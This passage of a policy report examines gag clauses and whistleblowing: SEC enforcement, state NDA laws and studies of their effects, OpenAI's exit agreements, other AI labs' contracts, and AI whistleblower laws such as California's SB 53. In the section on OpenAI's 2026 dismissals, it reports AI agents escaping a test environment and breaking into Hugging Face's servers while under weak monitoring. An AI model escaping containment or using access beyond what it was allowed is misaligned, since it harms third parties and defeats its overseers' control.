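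Publicity about enforcement can also prompt reports. In fiscal 2024 the SEC paid $1.5 million to a whistleblower who had learned of its case against one firm and then uncovered similar misconduct at another. As far as the SEC's description shows, that case did not concern a gag clause, but news of gag-clause cases could also prompt reports by reminding employees that the programme exists.

Many whistleblowers have no employment contract that could silence them. The SEC accepts tips from investors, competitors and people who analyse public data, and about 38% of those who received awards in fiscal 2024 were such outsiders. Their share of all tips may well be higher. The two most common subjects of tips that year were market manipulation and offering fraud, in which someone deceives investors to sell them securities. Ordinary investors can often see signs of both. Investors sometimes sign gag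 clauses too, as J.P. Morgan's releases and the agreements in the Collector's Coffee case show, but most have no reason to.

### Why the totals could hide a real effect

Even a very successful campaign against gag clauses could leave no trace in these totals. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies removed the clauses from contracts covering 100,000 people, that 1% of those people knew of a securities violation, and that the share of them who reported it doubled from 10% to 20%. The number of extra tips would be:

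100,000 × 1% × (20% − 10%) = 100

That is less than 0.4% of the tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. But 100 tips from insiders could matter more than thousands of complaints about falling share prices, so the benefit could be large even if the total barely changes.

The totals also don't measure whether people reported sooner. A gag clause may delay a report without preventing it, as with the Anheuser-Busch InBev witness, who resumed contact after a subpoena. Delay makes evidence harder to gather and may put a violation beyond the time limit for a lawsuit. The SEC can also reduce a whistleblower's award for unreasonable delay, as it did for three awards in fiscal 2024 and eight in fiscal 2025.

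No study appears to have isolated the effect of the Rule 21F-17 cases on tips, and the SEC's reports for fiscal 2024 and 2025 contain no estimate. Such a study would be difficult because the rule took effect nationwide at once, leaving no group of American companies outside it for comparison. Researchers could instead compare tips about penalised companies with tips about similar companies, before and after each settlement, but they would need to know which company each tip concerned, and the SEC rightly protects that information.

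The SEC could run the comparison itself and publish only totals, but it has been inconsistent about publishing statistics. *Going Darker*, a law review article, lists six kinds of data that the SEC dropped from its report for fiscal 2022, including the share of award winners who were insiders and the share whose tips opened new investigations. The SEC published both again for fiscal 2024, then left them out for fiscal 2025. Without the share of insiders, the public cannot tell whether the people most affected by gag clauses are reporting more.

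### How state laws allow a comparison

Some states passed NDA-narrowing laws, which bar employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. Researchers can compare these states with those that did not. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied the three states whose laws they considered broad enough.

| State | In force from | What employers may not hide | Applies to contracts already signed? |
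|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims | No |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices | No |

These laws protect a worker who speaks to anyone, including a journalist or a website, whereas the SEC's Rule 21F-17 protects only contact with the agency. But the laws deal with how employers treat their workers, so they do little for someone who discovers an accounting fraud.

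The usual way to measure the effect of such a law is called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in states with the law, measure how much it changed over the same period in states without it, and subtract. Say that complaints per 10,000 workers rose from 20 to 30 in the states with the law and from 22 to 26 elsewhere. These numbers are made up, and they give an estimated effect of:

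(30 − 20) − (26 − 22) = 6 extra complaints per 10,000 workers

A before-and-after comparison would have given 10. The subtraction removes changes that affected the whole country, such as a national scandal, and lasting differences between the states. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law took effect.

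Sockin and colleagues also compared the effect across industries, using what economists call a triple difference. If NDAs kept workers quiet, a law against broad NDAs should have more effect where more workers had signed one. Suppose the estimated effect is 6 extra complaints in industries with many NDAs and 2 in industries with few. The difference, 4, is better evidence about NDAs than either number because it excludes anything that affected all of a state's industries equally.

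The comparison depends on how common NDAs are in each industry, which the economists took from research covering 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms. In that research, 57% of workers were under an NDA, with shares ranging from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Because NDAs are common even in construction, the study can only compare industries that have more NDAs with industries that have fewer, not with an industry that has none.

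### What happened to employer reviews

The final version of the study, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), appeared in the journal PNAS. It uses millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the research institute where Sojourner works, gives these results for the period after the laws passed:

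| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average employer rating | About −6% |
| Mentions of harassment | +24% |
| Length of the "Cons" section | About +8% |
| Length of the "Pros" section | No change |
| Advice to management | +6% |

A 6% drop is about 0.2 stars for an employer rated 3.5 out of five. That is a large change for an average across whole industries, though modest for one firm.

Ratings seem to have fallen because people became more willing to describe bad experiences. Workplaces could instead have got worse, if employers invested less in their staff once they had less control over what staff could say, but the first explanation is simpler and fits the reviews better. Reviewers wrote more about what was wrong and no less about what was good, and ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ones. In the 2022 draft, first-time reviewers accounted for most of the effect, which suggests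 that the laws drew in people who had previously said nothing.

According to the draft, the laws also made Glassdoor reviewers about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, and the change was larger for very negative reviews and those that mentioned harassment. Leaving out such details makes a review harder to trace but also less useful to readers. A worker who expects a lawsuit would normally conceal more. Workers had reason to fear one, since more than 100 employers had gone to court to make Glassdoor identify reviewers, although most of them lost.

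The breadth of the effect is harder to explain. A complaint about low pay or a rude manager usually describes nothing unlawful, and these laws do not protect it. Many workers may have learned only that the rules on NDAs had loosened and assumed they could now speak freely. The draft gives some support for this. News coverage of NDAs peaked just before and during the laws' passage, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to that attention.

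The study is also limited as evidence about reporting to regulators. A law that leads people to write Glassdoor reviews may not lead many to send tips to the SEC, because a review takes a few minutes and needs no proof, while a tip may lead to years of interviews and put a career at risk.

### What happened to complaints to regulators

Two studies looked at complaints to government agencies, which are closer to what the SEC's rule protects. In their 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues found signs that the state laws led workers to file more complaints with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and with OSHA, the workplace safety agency. They described this evidence as consistent with an effect, a more cautious claim than they made about their results on reviews.

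*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, tracks OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers at individual facilities. It compares facilities in states that restricted NDAs with facilities elsewhere. These inspections and the violations reported both increased significantly after the laws. The effect was stronger in industries that rely heavily on NDAs and in firms where employees work longer hours.

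Inspections are a better measure than complaints because OSHA does not inspect a workplace after every complaint. The rise in violations also matters, because if the laws had mainly encouraged people with grudges and no evidence, inspectors would have made more visits without finding more violations.

Injuries fell at the sites concerned after these inspections, which is the most direct evidence that people had been getting hurt because workers stayed silent. But whistleblowers are most likely to call after an unusually bad period, and injuries would often fall afterwards even without an inspection. Employers also keep their own injury records and may record injuries differently after an inspection.

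Injuries rose at the same companies' sites in states without such laws once the inspections began. Cheng and colleagues call this a negative spillover. A company with a fixed safety budget might have moved money and experienced staff to the site that inspectors were watching, in which case the law helped one group of workers partly by putting another at greater risk. Or the company might have shifted dangerous work to a state where employees were less likely to report it, in which case total risk might have stayed the same while the complaints disappeared.

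Either way, counting only the benefits in the states with the laws would exaggerate the laws' overall benefit. A national rule such as the SEC's has an advantage over state laws because a company can't shift its risks to an American state that isn't covered. A company could still move activity abroad, or move questionable conduct into areas that securities law doesn't cover.

### How much of the effect comes from the contracts?

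Besides narrowing NDAs, all three state laws forbade employers to retaliate against workers who spoke out in the ways the law allowed. New Jersey also made anyone who tried to enforce a forbidden term liable for the other side's legal fees. A worker who spoke up afterwards may have been responding to these protections rather than to the limits on NDAs. Comparing industries doesn't fully separate the two effects, because protection from retaliation may matter most to the same workers who have signed NDAs.

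Comparing the states could help show whether the contracts had kept workers quiet. Outside California, a worker who had signed a broad NDA before the law was still bound by it. If those workers spoke up as quickly as Californians did, publicity or the new protections probably mattered more than the contracts. A slow rise in New Jersey and Illinois, as new contracts replaced old ones, would suggest that the contracts had held workers back.

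The #MeToo movement raises a similar difficulty. It led states to pass the laws by exposing how employers had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment, but it also encouraged people everywhere to talk about harassment. Comparing states removes the movement's nationwide effect, but not any extra effect in the states where it was strong enough to change the law. Sockin and colleagues found that ratings also fell after the revelations about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the laws. That drop was temporary, but publicity alone can evidently get people to speak.

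The pandemic also makes the safety complaints harder to interpret. It began about two months after the Illinois law took effect, and its timing and severity varied by state. A worker's complaint to OSHA about missing masks in 2020 would add to the apparent effect of an NDA law that had nothing to do with it. With so few states in the comparison, one unusual year in California or Illinois could shift the result considerably.

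Together, these studies make it likely that restricting gag clauses increases reporting to some degree. Reviews, agency complaints and inspections all moved in the same direction, and the effects on ratings and inspections were stronger where NDAs were more common, which a general change in attitudes would not obviously produce. The size of the effect is much less certain, and it is a poor guide to the effect of the SEC's cases. Dodd-Frank had offered awards and protection from retaliation for years before the KBR order, so the cases changed only the contracts and the publicity around them. A fair guess is that they had a smaller effect than the state laws, which changed several things at once.

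### Can a reassurance backfire?

One experiment suggests that promising people they won't suffer for making a report can do harm. Such a promise might have seemed a natural addition when companies such as KBR and BlueLinx wrote to people who had signed the old terms.

Wainberg and Perreault (2016), in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, asked participants to imagine working at an audit firm and learning of misconduct there. Some saw a description of the firm's whistleblower hotline that explicitly promised protection from particular kinds of retaliation. These participants perceived a greater risk of retaliation and were less willing to report than those who saw no such detail. The likely reason is that listing the punishments a firm promises not to use draws people's attention away from the misconduct and toward what could happen to them, such as losing their job.

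The participants only said what they would do in an imaginary case, so the result may overstate how much wording matters to someone who has discovered a real fraud. The promises also came from an employer, which has an interest in sounding safe. After state laws put legal force behind a similar promise, reviewers behaved as if they were less afraid, so protection itself is unlikely to be the problem.

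Most carve-outs already avoid this risk. KBR's, for example, told witnesses what they could do without listing the reprisals they might face. The experiment gives a reason to keep carve-outs and notices that way, plainly stating what people may do, whom they can contact and whether they can collect an award. Employees also need to know how the law protects them from retaliation, particularly that Dodd-Frank covers them only after they have reported to the SEC. A notice could say this briefly and link to the SEC's explanation, without describing each form of reprisal.

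Companies could test the wording of a notice cheaply by asking a sample of recipients whether they believe they could report a violation without telling the company, and how risky they think it would be. Comparing the number of tips that follow two versions of the notice would not work, because even BlackRock's 1,067 signers would probably produce too few tips to tell the versions apart.

### Do cash awards bring in more and better reports?

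The SEC objects to award waivers on the assumption that money affects whether people report. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on gag clauses. Much of it, though, comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a reward. This may explain the gap, but health care differs from other industries in many ways, and its employees may find fraud easier to recognise.

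Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, addressed that weakness by looking at differences in incentives within the False Claims Act. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. They also increased the share of lawsuits that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra money had attracted mostly weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

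Another worry is that paying whistleblowers weakens their moral reasons for reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment and found that rewards substantially increased reporting without much reducing the influence of other people's moral judgment. The experiment could not reproduce the loss of a career, but a reward would seem to matter more when people risk that loss. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which also concluded that awards increase reporting.

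The SEC's own figures are harder to interpret. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had caused the agency to open an investigation or examination and 20 had contributed significantly to one already under way. The SEC pays only for information that helped, so these figures don't measure the quality of the average tip. Dividing the number of awards by the number of tips in the same year would also be unreliable, because a case usually takes years to produce an award.

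Awards also attract claims that waste the agency's time. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Reading the tips takes staff time too. The office that sorts all incoming tips and complaints had 22 permanent attorneys in April 2024 and had processed more than 40,000 submissions the previous fiscal year, about 1,800 per attorney. It is not known whether the two people who sent some 33,000 tips hoped for an award.

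## What gag clauses have AI labs used?

OpenAI's gag clauses are the best documented. Until May 2024 the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and under its exit papers they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Whistleblowers then told the SEC that OpenAI's contracts contained several of the terms the agency had been penalising since the KBR case. No SEC action against OpenAI over those contracts has appeared in news coverage. Far less is public about other labs. This lack of information is only weak evidence that their contracts were better, because OpenAI's threat to equity was in its documents for about five years before outsiders learned of it.

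### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pays its staff partly in equity that vests in stages as they work. People normally treat vested equity as pay they keep when they leave.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives". Even acknowledging that the NDA existed would violate it, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees could lose their vested equity for refusing to sign or for speaking out after signing.

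Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision.

Vox then published documents that made Altman's denial that he knew harder to believe. OpenAI's separation letter required employees with vested units, the company's form of equity, to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave that company wide power to cancel units and decide who could sell them. Gizmodo interpreted the documents as evidence that Altman did know. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause, but these clauses were central to how the company controlled its equity. Kwon told staff that the provision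 dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents also show how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity. Another employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers without the threat to cancel that person's units, but the new terms would exclude the person from future opportunities to sell them.

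### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May 2024 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also removed the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. People who negotiate one are probably more senior than average, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

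This release let OpenAI's former staff criticise the company to anyone, whereas the one the SEC obtained from NeuStar only let former employees criticise it to regulators. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees had asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Before the release, any of the twelve who had signed the old terms would have risked their equity by doing this.

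OpenAI's changes were also narrower than an SEC settlement. They dealt with criticism and equity, but an employee with evidence of wrongdoing still needs to know whether an NDA stops them from handing it over. OpenAI's message, as Bloomberg reported it, did not mention reports to the government or whistleblower awards, unlike the notices KBR and BlueLinx had to send.

Outsiders also had trouble checking who had received the message. Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of past employees, and anyone left out might still have been unable to say so.

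### Why equity gives a company more leverage than severance

A NeuStar employee who refused to sign would have left without severance pay, but with all the pay they had already earned. An OpenAI employee who refused could lose vested equity, which employees regarded as theirs. Most people dislike a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, so a threat to vested equity is more effective than an offer of severance worth the same amount.

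The amounts are also far larger than most severance payments. OpenAI let staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). More than 600 current and former employees took part, selling an average of up to $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they do not trade on a stock exchange. Employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares. Newsio (2024), republishing CNBC's reporting, counts only three tender offers at OpenAI between its founding in 2015 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current employees did. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

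OpenAI could therefore influence people's finances long after they left. Earlier tender offers also penalised former employees who had joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). Another provision let the company buy back shares at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Owners of shares in a fast-growing company lose all the later growth if they have to sell early. OpenAI dropped the provision in June 2024 and promised to treat current and former employees equally in its annual tender offers, according to a second CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). About a month earlier, the company had promised not to cancel anyone's vested units.

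An example with invented figures shows why that first promise was not enough. Suppose that a departing researcher has vested units worth $3 million and sees a 10% chance that the company will cancel them if they refuse to sign. The expected loss is:

$3 million × 10% = $300,000

Now suppose that the company will certainly not cancel the units, but will keep the researcher out of every sale for five years. If the researcher values money 10% less for each year of waiting, and the price of the units stays the same, the units are now worth:

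$3 million ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $1.86 million

The wait costs the researcher about $1.14 million, almost four times the expected loss from the threat of cancellation. In practice the share price would change. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to about $500 billion in October 2025, so someone who could not sell in 2024 may have ended up richer. But nobody could have reliably predicted that, and a researcher with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of it.

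Equity also changes who has to go to court. Once a company has paid severance, it has to sue to get the money back. But if it controls its former employees' shares, it can impose a large loss by leaving someone out of the next sale, and the former employee then has to sue.

This leverage weakens when a lab's shares trade on a stock exchange, because former employees can sell them without the company's help after any initial restrictions end. Staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also depended on tender offers before the company went public in November 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported a planned offer in February, and Augment dates the sale to April.

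### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter to Gary Gensler dated 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post published the letter that month.

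Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) sets out the four kinds of violation that the lawyer, Stephen Kohn, listed. Each closely matches terms that the SEC had already penalised elsewhere.

| Alleged term at OpenAI | SEC clause type | Similar SEC case | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC | Non-disparagement clause | NeuStar | OpenAI confirmed that it used non-disparagement clauses. The missing exception is alleged. |
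| Company consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | Approval requirement | KBR, Guggenheim | Alleged |
| Secrecy about agreements that themselves break securities law | Confidentiality term with no exception | J.P. Morgan | Vox reported that signers could not acknowledge the NDA. |
| Waiver of whistleblower compensation | Award waiver | BlueLinx, BlackRock | Alleged |

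The alleged terms came from employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to Shah in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. The exit papers that Vox published therefore cannot confirm or refute the whole complaint. Kohn wrote that the whistleblowers had given the SEC the agreements. If so, the agency could easily check most of these claims, such as whether an agreement contains an award waiver.

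A term that requires employees to keep the agreement itself secret is a particular problem for the SEC. Taken literally, it prevents them from reporting a gag clause in the simplest way, by sending a copy to the agency that would declare it unlawful.

The threat to equity is the best-documented part of the case, but it is not among the four violations, and the SEC has no separate category for it. In earlier cases, the SEC treated the money at stake as part of what made a clause an obstacle, as with NeuStar's forfeited severance pay and the $75,000 that Brink's employees could owe. It could have treated OpenAI's vested units, which were worth far more, the same way.

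OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC's past cases suggest that neither answer would have been a full defence. The agency penalised Guggenheim even though its parent company had a better policy, and KBR even though it had corrected its statement. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back any equity resembles KBR's reply that it had never enforced its statement.

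Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, to inspect every contract with an NDA, including those with investors, and to have companies tell current and past employees that the terms were void. He also asked it to pay awards to people who report unlawful NDAs. This would help because most penalties for gag clauses alone are too small to lead to an award.

The SEC seems to have imposed something close to a fine for each agreement on several other companies two months later. The number of OpenAI's agreements is not public, but 500 agreements at $9,750 each would have cost the company about $4.9 million. That is less than the average participant received in the October 2025 share sale, so the fine alone would have been a weak deterrent.

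Following the agency's normal practice, an SEC spokesperson declined to say whether it had received a submission. No action has been reported, but the SEC may still have investigated the complaint, because it can close an investigation without announcing it. OpenAI was not among the seven public companies that the SEC penalised for similar terms in September 2024.

### Senator Grassley's questions

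Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, obtained the whistleblowers' letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. Grassley (2024) set a deadline of 15 August for answers to three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could it supply the new versions?
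- How many requests to disclose information to federal authorities had it received from employees since 2023, and which had it allowed?
- How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The request for the new agreements was the most useful, because anyone can compare their wording with the SEC's orders. The number of employee requests to contact a regulator would be harder to interpret. If OpenAI had received none, its staff might have had nothing to report or been unwilling to tell their employer that they wanted to call a regulator. The company's records would also miss employees who ignored the requirement and reported in secret.

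On the same day, Altman posted that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity. That addressed the exit agreements but not the alleged consent requirement or award waiver, which were more important to the SEC complaint.

### What is known about other labs

On 4 June 2024, before the SEC complaint became public, a group of AI workers called on companies across the industry to let employees raise concerns about risks with regulators and the public. Protecting warnings to the public would go beyond Rule 21F-17(a). Most of the workers who signed the open letter, *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*, had worked at OpenAI, but one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed.

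**Anthropic** also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. That was two weeks after the first Vox report about OpenAI, so the publicity probably contributed to the change.

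McCandlish also wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. The assurance was useful but narrower than a release from the clause. A former employee who wanted to criticise how the company treated its staff or investors would have had to decide whether the assurance applied.

In September 2026 an Axios headline described Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as a whistleblower who "gave up his equity to leave the company" (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). His case differed from the OpenAI case because he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Ordinary vesting gives employees a reason to stay, which can delay a warning from someone who wants to resign before speaking publicly.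 But it does not restrict what they say after they leave, and Coxon warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI as he left.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing was public by late October 2026. Companies usually have to attach their main contracts with senior executives to such filings, so outsiders can look for carve-outs. But those contracts are a poor guide to what researchers sign, as the delay in correcting Brink's rank-and-file agreements showed. The listing more clearly benefits Anthropic's staff because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects them when they internally report suspected securities fraud.

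**Meta** has enforced a non-disparagement clause, although not over AI safety. In March 2025 it won an emergency arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had criticised the company in a memoir, *Careless People*. The order, based on her severance agreement, barred her from promoting the book. Wynn-Williams had also filed a complaint with the SEC, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in April. Rule 21F-17(a) protected her complaint to the SEC but not her similar statements to readers.

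In a 2016 lawsuit, a **Google** employee alleged that the company's confidentiality rules kept staff from reporting illegal conduct to the authorities, and Google later settled. The case concerned the parent company, not its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Press reports about DeepMind's own contracts have mostly concerned non-compete clauses, which delay a move to a rival but do not stop anyone from speaking. No exit agreement from DeepMind or **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have become public as OpenAI's did.

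Whistleblowing policies might give some idea of what staff at these labs may report, but most labs were slow to publish theirs. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy, which it did after the reports about its exit agreements. Outsiders can check a published policy for the kind of ban that Guggenheim had in its compliance manual, but they can't tell from the policy whether an employee's contract contradicts it.

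### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over the company's confidentiality policy and contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI did not base the dismissals on a non-disparagement clause or a separation agreement, so this was not a contract-clause case.

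OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly explain what the researchers had shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, the company had a legitimate reason to protect it, since such details could help someone break into its systems.

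The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they made public on 8 October. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation and replied that "talking to METR" was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

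OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports this along with the researchers' denial that they ever gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, since many people who work on security use them simply because they prefer private conversations. They also make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared.

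Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to their letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This supports the case for listening to insiders, regardless of what the three researchers shared.

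The law probably does not protect what OpenAI accused the dismissed employees of doing. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be legally protected, though he added that this did not make the dismissals right. The boundary for disclosures is hard to draw when a company invites an evaluator in and assigns employees to work with it, because those employees have to share some inside information to do their jobs.

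The researchers fear that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Rule 21F-17(a) would not cover such a chilling effect. HomeStreet was trying to identify an SEC whistleblower, but OpenAI's reported search of the phones concerned contact with a private organisation. A carve-out for reports to government agencies would not have covered that contact either.

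## What do AI whistleblower laws say about gag clauses?

California's SB 53 is the only American AI law in force that limits gag clauses, and its strongest terms cover only a small group of safety staff. Illinois copied the ban into a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but attached no penalty to it. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower terms. The main federal bill would stop companies from enforcing clauses that waive its protections, but not from writing them. The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which the EU's AI Act extends to cover breaches of the AI Act.

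| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | A bill, not enacted as of August 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches from August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Safety staff; other employees only for reports of lawbreaking | Safety staff; other employees under a general law | Nobody | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff |
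| Subjects | Catastrophic risks, lawbreaking | Catastrophic risks, lawbreaking; other dangers under a general law | – | Federal violations, mishandled dangers, security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | The same, plus the state emergency agency | – | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
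| Limits on contracts and policies | Bans those that prevent a protected report | Same ban | – | No ban | Penalties for hindering a report |
| Waivers void? | No express term | No express term | – | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue | Covered employees | Nobody under the Act itself; employees under a general law | – | The whistleblower, after a complaint to the Labor Department | The whistleblower, under national law |
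| Penalty | No fine in the section; legal fees | None for gag clauses | – | No fine; double back pay and damages | Set by each country |

### California's ban

SB 53 regulates frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, forbids them to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a policy or contract that prevents certain employees from reporting. A developer therefore breaks the law by signing such a contract, even if it never enforces it. The SEC had to reach the same position through settlements.

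SB 53's wording is weaker in another respect. It bans contracts that "prevent" a report, while Rule 21F-17(a) bans any action to "impede" one. A requirement to get the company's consent, like KBR's, clearly prevents a report when the company refuses. A requirement only to notify the company, like one of BlueLinx's, exposes the whistleblower but doesn't prevent a report in the ordinary sense. It would be even harder to argue that CBRE's no-complaint statement prevents one. A California court could read "prevent" broadly, but no court seems to have ruled on this yet.

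The ban protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises this definition as narrow. The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not cover an engineer who maintains the training software, or a recruiter or lawyer who sees a worrying memo.

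LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees when they report a violation of SB 53, but only covered employees when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, so they have neither protection.

The definition does not mention former employees either, though the best-known AI gag clauses were in exit papers. When a lab gives a departing safety researcher a lifelong non-disparagement clause, the researcher is still a covered employee, but the clause mostly applies after the job ends. Applying the ban to such clauses would serve its purpose, but a company could answer that a person who has left is no longer responsible for assessing anything.

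A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

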